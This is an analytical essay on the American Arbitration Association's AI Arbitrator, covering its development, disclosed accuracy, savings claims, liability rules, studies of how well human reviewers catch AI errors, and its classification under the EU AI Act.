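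According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AI Arbitrator was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators tested successive versions. The tool uses OpenAI's language models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of an article in The Verge.

"Trained on 1,500 awards" could therefore mean that the developers used the awards to adjust a model's weights, or that they used them to write prompts, supply examples and run tests without changing OpenAI's model. McKinsey's account of prompts and agents fits the second reading better, though Akin Gump uses the term "fine-tuned", which normally implies the first. The difference affects maintenance, because prompts that worked well with one model may work worse when OpenAI replaces it.

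| Actor | Contribution to the tool | Control in a live case |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Commissioned it, supplied the awards, governs it | Rules, updates, monitoring, roster of arbitrators |
| QuantumBlack | Helped to design and build it | No role under the rules |
| OpenAI | Supplied the underlying models | No role under the rules |
| Construction experts | Labelled examples and tested versions | None, unless the software selects one as arbitrator |
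| Parties | None | Can correct the summaries |
| Human arbitrator | Usually none | Can rewrite and must sign the award |

The AAA's descriptions of the software's role vary. Its website presents the AI mainly as an analytical and summarising tool that makes no case decisions on its own. Yet under rule R-2(c) both parties consent to have it "make a preliminary decision in the case". The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an interview with its technology chief, Diana Didia, describes the tool as performing substantive legal analysis and proposing outcomes, which is closer to the rules. The description in the rules is the one to rely on, because the parties agree to the rules.

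### What the AAA has disclosed about accuracy

Didia gave further detail in the American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation for UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The presentation, rules, FAQs and interview together outline the governance reasonably well but include almost none of the results.

| Subject | What the AAA or its partners have disclosed | What those documents leave out |
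|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | OpenAI's models | The version used in a given case |
| Testing | Evaluation on completed cases before launch | How many cases, and whether the developers had also trained on them |
| Error rate | "Human parity" is the benchmark | Any figure, or a definition of an error |
| Bias | The AAA evaluates the system for potential bias | Which biases, by what test, with what result |
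| Version changes | Upgraded systems need revalidation | Scores before and after, and notice to parties with a pending case |
| Monitoring | Continuous performance scoring and review of human edits | How often arbitrators change the draft, or its outcome |

The AAA's website also lists a technical overview and notes for release 1.6 of the software. A party's lawyer should read both, then put any remaining questions to the AAA before opting in.

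Human parity is a sensible standard because arbitrators also make mistakes and often disagree, but applying it requires measuring how often arbitrators agree with each other. The AAA could give 200 completed cases to a second arbitrator who had not seen the awards. If that arbitrator reached the original result in 170 cases, human agreement would be 85%, and a tool that also matched 170 would have reached parity by that measure.

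The two sets of 30 disagreements could still be very different. The second arbitrator would probably disagree with the first in close cases. The software might get some of those right but fail in easy ones, for example because the decisive exhibit was a photograph of a handwritten note. An arbitrator who knew about that weakness could check every photograph, but could not learn of it from the 85% figure alone.

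The test cases also have to be new to the software. McKinsey presents the annotated cases as a foundation for building the tool and for "continuously evaluating" it. That works if the developers kept some cases back for testing, but a system tested on the cases used to build it will score better than it would on new ones.

A software update could also change the outcome of a case. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which two versions of the same AI model differed on 11 of 99 disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The experiment did not test the AAA's system, which has more structure and a human at the end, but an 11% difference is large enough for the version to matter to a losing party. Rule R-2(b) fixes the version of the rules on the day of filing, but the rules don't fix the version of the software,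 so it could be updated between the roofer's submission and the draft award.

### Use so far and the changes of 2026

As of March 2026, four months after its launch, the tool had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes the slow early demand partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use the tool, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. Once a dispute has arisen, the side that benefits from delay has little reason to accept a faster procedure. The AAA's product page gives percentages for time and money saved, but not the number of cases or awards.

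The AAA has expanded the tool's scope anyway. The National Law Review had reported that the AAA planned to add disputes between insurers and healthcare providers next. By early December 2026, the product page listed two-party, documents-only commercial cases as well as construction. Commercial disputes range from unpaid invoices to failed software projects, so good results on construction cases would not be enough to show that the tool is accurate across that range.

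In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on its own submissions. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The AAA promotes it for planning and settlement preparation, and Quinn Emanuel says the AAA also hopes that trying the simulator, with little at stake, will reduce scepticism about the AI Arbitrator.

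Parties could use the simulator to game the AI arbitrator, and the AAA should take that risk seriously. A party could run its brief through the simulator, see which argument failed, and rewrite it until it won, then file the polished brief in a real case. Lawyers have long rehearsed before mock arbitrators, but until now they could not rehearse before a copy of the system that would draft the award. The tactic is limited because the simulator lacks the opponent's submissions and the opponent can use it too. However, a contractor with a legal department is more likely to use the simulator this way than a roofer without one.

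On 26 May the American Arbitration Association (2026) appointed Jennifer Reeves, a former innovation lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, as its first vice president for legal AI governance. She chairs the AI governance committee and is responsible for developing the AAA's register of AI risks, according to BriefGlance's *AAA Creates First Legal AI Governance Role to Operationalize Responsible Innovation* (2026).

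In September the AAA launched an AI ambassador program in which, according to the American Arbitration Association (2026), leading arbitrators and mediators address emerging AI issues. Law360's *AAA Launches New Group To Navigate AI In Arbitration* describes the program's purpose similarly. The ambassadors may give useful advice, but they are drawn from the AAA's own circle, so they cannot replace an outside audit.

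McCormack, the tool's most prominent advocate, left the AAA soon afterwards. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* gave the departure date as 2 October and said the chief development officer, a former board member, would lead the AAA in the interim. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that McCormack was joining the legal AI company Clio as general manager of its judiciary business. The departure shows that commitments made in speeches and interviews are weak, though it is no sign of trouble with the tool. Didia told UNCITRAL that the AAA could slow or pause the tool's expansion. A rule requiring a pause when accuracy fell below a published level would bind whoever runs the AAA next.

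### Where the savings figures come from

Estimates of the savings differ, and none is based on a published set of completed cases. The earliest appeared in the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) published a wider range in a commentary the following January.

| Source | Time | Cost | Stated basis |
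|---|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association, October 2025 | 20–25% faster | At least 35% lower | "Early testing" |
| Alvarez & Marsal, January 2026 | 20–35% faster | 30–50% lower | Projection |
| Akin Gump, February 2026 | 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | At least 35% lower | AAA projection for time, trials for cost |
| American Arbitration Association, December 2026 | 20–25% faster | 35–45% lower | "Early results" |

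The AAA published its first figures before the launch, so they cannot come from real cases. Its website now attributes the same 20–25% to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". The main panel also extends the savings to commercial disputes, although the tests covered only construction. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* more cautiously calls the cost figures "early estimates".

The figures for time are also inconsistent. Cutting 60–75 days by 20–25% leaves 45–60 days. Reaching 30–45 days would require a cut of 40–50%, if the low and high ends of the two ranges correspond.

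The timetable in the rules is slower still. The contractor has 10 business days to opt in, the three submissions take 10 each, and the award takes five. That makes 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the feedback stage, any extensions or a counterclaim. The parties can finish sooner by filing early, because most deadlines run from the previous filing. Any time saved would therefore depend mostly on the parties, since the software can speed up only the last part.

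The AAA's FAQ and product page do not define the baseline for the 35–45% cost saving. If it covers only what the parties pay the AAA and the arbitrator, a $2,500 case would otherwise cost about $3,850 to $4,550. The saving would be $1,350 to $2,050, which is meaningful to someone claiming $18,000. If the percentage includes lawyers' fees, the saving depends on how much the parties would have spent on lawyers, and the tool does not write their submissions.

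### Objections and the AAA's answers

The most common worry is that the human arbitrator starts from a machine's draft, and people tend to accept recommendations too readily (automation bias). Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* suggests that parties would want to know how often human review changes the AI's decision.

The AAA answers that the arbitrator receives special training and intervenes before the draft exists, by editing the issues and commenting on the analysis. Didia adds that human arbitrators get tired and work under time pressure, whereas the software processes every line. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* defends the tool as a "supervised workflow" with a deliberately narrow scope.

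Several checkpoints are better than one signature at the end, but at each one the arbitrator is responding to the AI's version of the case. A simple improvement would be to have the arbitrator read the submissions and record a provisional view in two or three sentences before opening the AI's analysis. Writing the note would take ten minutes, and it could be used as evidence if the losing party later alleged that nobody had exercised human judgment.

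Publishing the rate of changes would be of limited use, because if arbitrators changed the outcome in 2% of cases, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be passive. The AAA could find out which by giving some arbitrators a completed case with a deliberate error in the draft and counting how many noticed it.

#### The institution as its own examiner

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a stake in how arbitrators use its AI Arbitrator, whereas an institution normally has no stake in how an arbitrator works. In April 2025 slides on how it selects uses for AI, the AAA listed economic value to itself, meaning higher revenue or lower costs, among the criteria. It also has sole authority to interpret the AI Led Arbitration Rules. If an arbitrator approved every draft within minutes, the AAA would have to decide whether to disqualify that person for lack of diligence,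 and doing so would raise doubts about its own product.

The AAA's conflict of interest is limited, since it is a not-for-profit body and gains nothing from a win for either the roofer or the contractor. In the Alvarez & Marsal commentary, Smiley and Rogers point out that no major institution had staked its reputation on such a tool before, and a scandal would damage the AAA's much larger traditional business. The AAA's governance committee, risk register and power to pause are worth having.

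The figures are also all internal. A supplier's own accuracy figures can be much higher than an outsider's, as they were for Thomson Reuters' research tool. The AAA could let independent researchers run the AI Arbitrator on past files that it had held back and removed the names from. Confidentiality makes this laborious but not impossible, since AAA staff have already annotated more than a thousand cases.

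#### Bias in the old awards

An AAA representative, Ms Gitman, explained in Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". If past arbitrators were too hard on small subcontractors with poor paperwork, a system that faithfully replicated their judgment would be too. That bias would affect every draft the software produced, while one harsh arbitrator affects only a few cases a year.

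Akin Gump relays the AAA's answer that it detected and corrected biases and that construction specialists gave regular feedback. That is plausible, but the specialists come from the same profession as the arbitrators who wrote the awards and may share their habits. The AAA could test for bias directly by changing details that should not matter. For example, it could run the roofer's case twice with the same legal facts, once with a family firm as claimant and once with a national company. If the results regularly differed, that would show a bias that could not be found by reviewing a single award.

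#### A signature on a system nobody outside can inspect

In its October 2025 FAQ, the AAA says that if the AI gets something wrong, the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies". This is reasonable for a single award. The draft cites the record, so the arbitrator can compare a sentence with the exhibit it cites, such as a text message, without understanding how a neural network works.

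But an arbitrator who handles four cases a year cannot notice that the software consistently undervalues text messages, or that its accuracy fell after the last update. Only the AAA sees enough drafts to detect such patterns. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) takes a better position than the FAQ because it says the technology should be accountable to both the humans and the institutions responsible for the process. The arbitrator should be responsible for the award and the AAA for the system, including a duty to warn arbitrators about weaknesses it has found.

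### Who is liable if the tool is defective

Rule R-12(c) excludes the liability of the AAA and the human arbitrator for "any action or omission connected to the arbitration". The exclusion covers claims for injunctions as well as money. Under R-12(d), the parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness.

Suppose an update stops the software from reading text inside images. The roofer's only proof of the site manager's promise is a screenshot. The draft award rejects the claim for lack of evidence, the arbitrator signs it, and the same thing happens in 39 other cases before the AAA notices.

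On its face, R-12 covers this, because installing a faulty update is an action and its effect on the roofer's award is connected to the arbitration. American courts would probably be sympathetic to the AAA too. They generally give arbitrators immunity similar to a judge's and extend it to institutions that administer cases, so that losing parties cannot reopen a dispute by suing those who handled it.

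That reason is weak here, because the roofer would be complaining about a product that failed in 40 cases, and a court could examine the update without reopening the merits of any of them. The AAA also made the design decisions before the roofer's arbitration began, acting more like a software company than a case administrator. A court might therefore read "connected to the arbitration" narrowly, or refuse to enforce the waiver if the AAA had been grossly negligent, as courts in many American states do with other contracts. The roofer would have a further argument in a claim over misleading advertising, since the AAA made its promises before the roofer accepted the rules. These arguments are untested for an AI tool, and few people would finance a test case over $18,000.

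R-12 does not mention QuantumBlack, which built the tool, or McKinsey or OpenAI, so it gives them no express protection. They have little need for it, because the roofer has no contract with any of them and American courts are usually reluctant to let someone outside a contract recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. QuantumBlack could also argue that the human arbitrator should have opened the screenshot. The AAA could claim under its own contract with QuantumBlack, but if the AAA owes the parties nothing, it has little loss to recover.

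A party is then left with challenging the award in court. The consent in R-2(c) makes it hard to object that software drafted the decision. It does not cover an arbitrator who signed without reviewing anything, because the parties agreed to a human who reviews the draft, revises it as needed and validates it. The best evidence of whether the arbitrator did so would be the draft, the arbitrator's edits and the times the arbitrator opened each document. Rule R-11 lets a party request documents stored on the platform, but only those that the AAA itself decides are not privileged or confidential.

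Like LaPaglia's, the claim is too small for a federal court, so the roofer would almost certainly have to challenge the award in a state court. If the AAA discovered the fault after the usual three-month deadline for a challenge, the roofer would be too late. Akin Gump warns that if an award needs enforcement abroad, the losing party could argue that it was not "made by arbitrators", as the New York Convention requires, or that it violates local public policy.

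The AAA could fix much of this without giving up its immunity. It could add a rule requiring it to notify the parties whenever it finds a defect that may have affected their award, and allowing either party to have a human arbitrator decide the case afresh at the AAA's expense. The parties would have to accept the rule when they opt in, because the winner would have little reason to agree to it afterwards. Rehearing all 40 cases at the full $2,500 each would cost the AAA $100,000, which is modest for an institution of its size but would still give it a good reason to test the next update more carefully.

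## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching its AI Arbitrator's errors. Tribunals that use other AI tools rely on the same safeguard, usually with less structure. Quinn Emanuel hopes that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" with the AAA's drafts, but experienced judges have signed faulty AI-assisted drafts. Lawfare reports that two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations. They were Judge Neals of New Jersey and Judge Wingate. Judge Wingate's order referred to non-existent allegations, parties and declarations, according to ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*.

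There seems to be no published experiment in which arbitrators review AI drafts. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with law students, lay people, teachers and doctors. It suggests that reviewers do much better when they can easily reach the original documents, and worse when they start from a wrong answer.

### Law students who caught most of the AI's mistakes

The best evidence that review works comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. If a defendant never responds, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, but its staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

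The researchers then built an AI assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and links to the supporting passage in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned the assistant averaged about 94% accuracy and 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 88% and 49 seconds for the others.

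Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes and raised fewer false alarms than unaided students. Unaided students did worst at checking the date of the last payment, where 41% of their objections were justified, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. False alarms matter in arbitration too, because they can lead a reviewer to introduce errors into a correct draft.

The results were weaker for the rarest and most serious defects. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students caught eight and assisted students caught nine. Those numbers are too small to prove much either way. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which may have lowered the slower group's accuracy. In addition, the researchers were testing their own product.

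The task suited this kind of review because the questions were narrow, the answers were in the file, and a student could confirm a payment date faster than find it. An arbitrator in the invented Brazilian dispute could follow a link to the Portuguese e-mail and check the verb just as quickly, but would still have to judge whether the e-mail amounted to notice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

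One way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on 150 lay people in Spain. Each read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A simulated AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards.

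In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, against 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change their own. Only 43.2% of them were right at that stage, which was not significantly better than the other group at the same step.

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's wrong answer and 32 were right afterwards. Only ten adopted the AI's verdict, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong answer mostly made people hedge. An arbitrator can easily hedge on damages by awarding an amount between two figures, but usually cannot hedge on whether a party gave notice.

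A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had a similar result. Those who judged first again made better initial judgments, but after seeing the AI's answers, only 31.3% of them were right in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the other group. Judging first helped more in some earlier studies. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, people asked to choose healthier ingredients made better final decisions if they had committed to a choice before seeing bad AI advice.

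Later work has not found a way to prevent these errors entirely. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave participants a fictional diagnostic task and a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But in a further experiment, people who had been warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. Matute, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, had earlier found with Vicente that participants kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. An arbitrator could likewise repeat a tool's mistakes in the next case, even without using the tool.

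### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Anchoring on a first answer

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees. Researchers often measure it by how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose an arbitrator first puts the damages for delay at $4 million, then sees $7 million in an AI draft and awards $5.5 million. The arbitrator moved $1.5 million of the $3 million toward the draft's figure, so the weight given to the draft is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5.

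Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did. This may be rational, since moving halfway towards good independent advice can be sensible, and the experts performed better overall with the AI. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether the behaviour should be called anchoring bias. But if the $7 million rests on a mistake that the arbitrator cannot see, moving halfway towards it adds an unjustified $1.5 million to the award.

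#### Automation bias

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts abandoned a correct earlier answer after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, but the study did not have anyone repeat the task without AI.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

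| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These studies cannot fully separate trust in machines from the influence of any first answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated the two by varying only who was said to have given a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had given it and others that an AI had. The work deserved either 8 or 2, which the teachers could work out from a list of right and wrong answers.

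When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from the AI. The 22% is a regression estimate, and the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, thinking it came from the AI made no significant difference. Arbitrators might similarly trust an AI draft that rejects a claim for poor paperwork more than one that excuses the paperwork, though nobody has tested this.

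#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half the images. Under the limit, participants did not abandon correct answers for wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Collins describes another experiment in which people had between 10 and 25 seconds to make a prediction, and those with the most time were more likely to depart from bad advice. Arbitrators have hours rather than seconds, but an arbitrator paid a flat fee still has a reason to stop early.

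#### What a summary leaves out

A sceptical reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an omission from an AI summary, because everything in the summary may be true. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of AI risks in judicial work, therefore treats omission separately from fabrication.

Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that extracts facts from a witness transcript and lists those missing from the AI summary. Transcripts in their collection averaged about 3,760 lines. They have not published a trial with users, and a language model also compiles the list, so the list may miss the same facts as the summary.

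Having AI highlight the original document may be safer than having it write a summary, because an important sentence the AI misses is still on the page for the reader to find. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting or no AI help. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time students took by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

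### When two checks count as one

An invented example shows why adding a reviewer may achieve little. Suppose an AI tool produces 100 draft awards, and 10 contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors finds six and leaves four. The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of those four the second one can find:

| Second reviewer | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Independent, and also catches 60% | 1.6 |
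| Catches only 20% of what the first missed | 3.2 |
| Misses the same errors | 4 |

The figure of 1.6 comes from multiplying 10 by 0.4 twice. This works only if the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder than average for the second to find.

That assumption fails if both read the same AI summary. Suppose six of the errors are visible in the summary, while the other four arose because it left something out. Every careful reader would find only the first six, so a three-member tribunal relying on the summary could catch no more errors than a single arbitrator. It would be better for one arbitrator to work from the original file without opening the summary. If that arbitrator caught 60% of the remaining four errors, 1.6 would be left after all.

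The AI Arbitrator's two human checks, by the parties and the arbitrator, are partly independent because the parties know their own evidence.

AI reviewers show a similar pattern. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so using different systems did help. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

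Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's prediction as independent when they were not. An arbitrator who forms a view after reading an AI summary, then finds the same view in the AI's draft, could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

### What the tested remedies achieve

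Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer make a better initial judgment, but Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong AI answer can still lead them to abandon it. Recording the arbitrator's provisional view would at least make any later change visible, and the arbitrator should have to identify the evidence that justified the change. Agudo and colleagues propose that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person examine any disagreement. A three-member tribunal could do this at little extra cost, but a sole arbitrator has no colleague to examine the disagreement.

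Checking a sample of statements against the source documents works well for catching errors that those documents contradict. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, by looking up lines in the original accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment did not test people, who get tired and may look up the wrong line. If an award has 400 references and one is seriously wrong, checking 40 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Random samples are useful for estimating a tool's error rate, but an arbitrator looking for an error that could change the result should start with the passages that decide the case. Neither random nor targeted checks reveal omissions.

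Researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, not to improve it. The closest evidence on improvement is indirect. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, but they also warn that a bad first impression can make people reject good advice. Planted errors could also give arbitrators practice, which they might need because real errors are rare. At the invented rate of 10 serious errors in 100 drafts, an arbitrator with four AI drafts a year would meet one about every two and a half years.

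**Training** was tested in the largest trial. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. Some received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, some received the assistant and a general technology course, and the rest received only the course. In districts with typical exposure to the trained judges, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The training also steered judges away from asking open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify. According to The Decoder, the training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use the AI only to write up their reasoning.

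That is encouraging, but appeal rates do not show how many AI errors the judges caught, because a party won't appeal over an error it doesn't notice.

None of these experiments tested **required written reasons**. In ARIHQ, the Quebec judge argued that writing reasons is part of deciding, but this supports the requirement only if the reviewer writes the reasons. Asking the AI for its reasons may not help, since the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In a useful trial, half the arbitrators would write a paragraph on the strongest argument against the draft before signing it, and researchers would compare how many planted errors each half caught.

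A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an agent's work. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An arbitrator saying they are satisfied with a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is right.

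### From the laboratory to a paid arbitrator

An experienced arbitrator should do better than most of these participants. Agudo's participants were lay people with no stake in the result, whereas an arbitrator has a reputation to protect and can spend a day on one document. Rosbach and colleagues also found that professional experience reduced reliance on the AI. But even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Digital Health Insights also reports research in which doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI's classification errors.

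People do not always defer to AI either. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) found in two experiments that mock jurors did not tend to defer to sentencing decisions by either an AI or a human judge. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on criminal courts and finds that AI tools had a modest effect or none on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. But people who ignore a tool do not necessarily catch its errors. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and, on average, gained nothing from them.

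Arbitration's biggest advantage is its two opposing sides. In the Los Angeles cases, the defendants had not responded, so nobody was there to point out a defect. In an arbitration, the owner's lawyers will usually notice if a summary changes the engineer's "might" to "will", provided the tribunal lets them see the summary.

Human review can also work less well in practice than in the laboratory. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. About a fifth of the participants in their second experiment accepted at least one wrong answer, while officials using the real system reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the officials' agreement includes cases where the system was right. Still, only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend, which makes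 such a low rate of disagreement hard to explain by accuracy alone.

Outsiders may accept weak human review. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than human ones, but adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer did very little. Among Black liberals, the gap closed only partly. Commercial parties with lawyers may be harder to satisfy, but an institution could still gain considerable trust by adding a reviewer, even one who catches no errors.

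## The EU AI Act: which actor the law would regulate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human reviewers of some AI systems to have competence, training and authority, so public acceptance of a reviewer would not be enough. It also requires whoever builds the system to design it for human review. The Act bans a few uses of AI, leaves most alone, and reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, those duties will apply to some of the tools arbitrators use.

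Most of the Act's duties fall on two actors, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally under its own authority. Several people and companies in an arbitration could fit each description, and lawyers disagree about which of them should carry the duties.

### How a tool for arbitrators becomes high-risk

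Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law and applying the law to the facts, "or to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025), in *Clashing Frameworks*, trace that last phrase to the European Parliament, since the original proposal did not mention dispute resolution outside the courts. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, gives the risks as "potential biases, errors and opacity".

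The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, contain the official reading of point 8(a). By early December the Commission did not appear to have adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission sets two conditions for a dispute resolution tool to fall under point 8(a) of Annex III. First, the tool must be for an alternative dispute resolution (ADR) body whose proceedings produce legal effects for the parties. Arbitration normally qualifies because an award is binding, while mediation usually does not. Second, the tool's purpose must be to help that body research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Point 8(a) joins those two activities with "and", but the Commission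 treats either one as sufficient. In Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), Maxi Scherer, president of the LCIA in London, notes that this reading covers many more tools. Unlike some other entries in Annex III, point 8(a) is not limited to systems that evaluate individuals, so it can cover a tool used in a dispute between two construction companies.

Adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class. In paragraph 70, the Commission explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The duty of oversight follows from that classification. The Commission's reading must be right, because otherwise the Act's rules on human oversight would apply only to systems that had none.

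The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on its AI Act help desk, lists examples in three groups. Most are about courts, but the Commission says that they can guide dispute resolution too.

| Group | What the tool does | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | It helps to interpret and apply the law |
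| High-risk | Selects precedents from the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | It assists in the core judicial task |
| High-risk | Extracts facts in repetitive cases, finds similar decisions and suggests wording | Its parts may together influence the outcome |
| Outside | Transcribes hearings | It records without analysing |
| Outside | Searches the evidence and builds a chronology | It organises material without evaluating it |
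| Outside | Assigns cases by specialisation and workload | It is administrative |
| Exempt | Proofreads a judgment that a judge has drafted | It improves finished human work |
| Exempt | Flags facts in the file that a finished draft does not address | It checks the draft without suggesting an answer |

Organising and interpreting are harder to separate than the table suggests. The Commission accepts that a bad transcript could affect someone's fundamental rights, yet leaves transcription outside the high-risk class. The arbitration practitioner and academic Appleton (2026), in *Targeted consultation on the draft guidelines*, puts translation outside it as well. On that view, none of the high-risk duties would apply to the tool that turned "might" into "will" in the invented Brazilian dispute, even though its mistake could decide whether the contractor is found to have given notice.

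Chronologies are harder to classify because the software may organise evidence or interpret it. Listing the engineer's e-mail by date and quoting it organises the evidence, but describing it as "contractor gives notice of delay" interprets it. The Commission acknowledges a similar shift when software goes on to summarise a transcript or select its key arguments. Arbitrators should therefore look at what the tool writes, whatever the vendor calls the feature.

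### The exemption for tools that do not influence the outcome

Under article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on this exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions. With examples from arbitration, they are:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting exhibits into folders or finding duplicates.
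2. It improves the result of completed human work, such as the style of an award that the arbitrator has already written.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review. It might compare the interest rate in a finished award with the rates in the tribunal's previous awards.
4. It does preparatory work, such as indexing the file.

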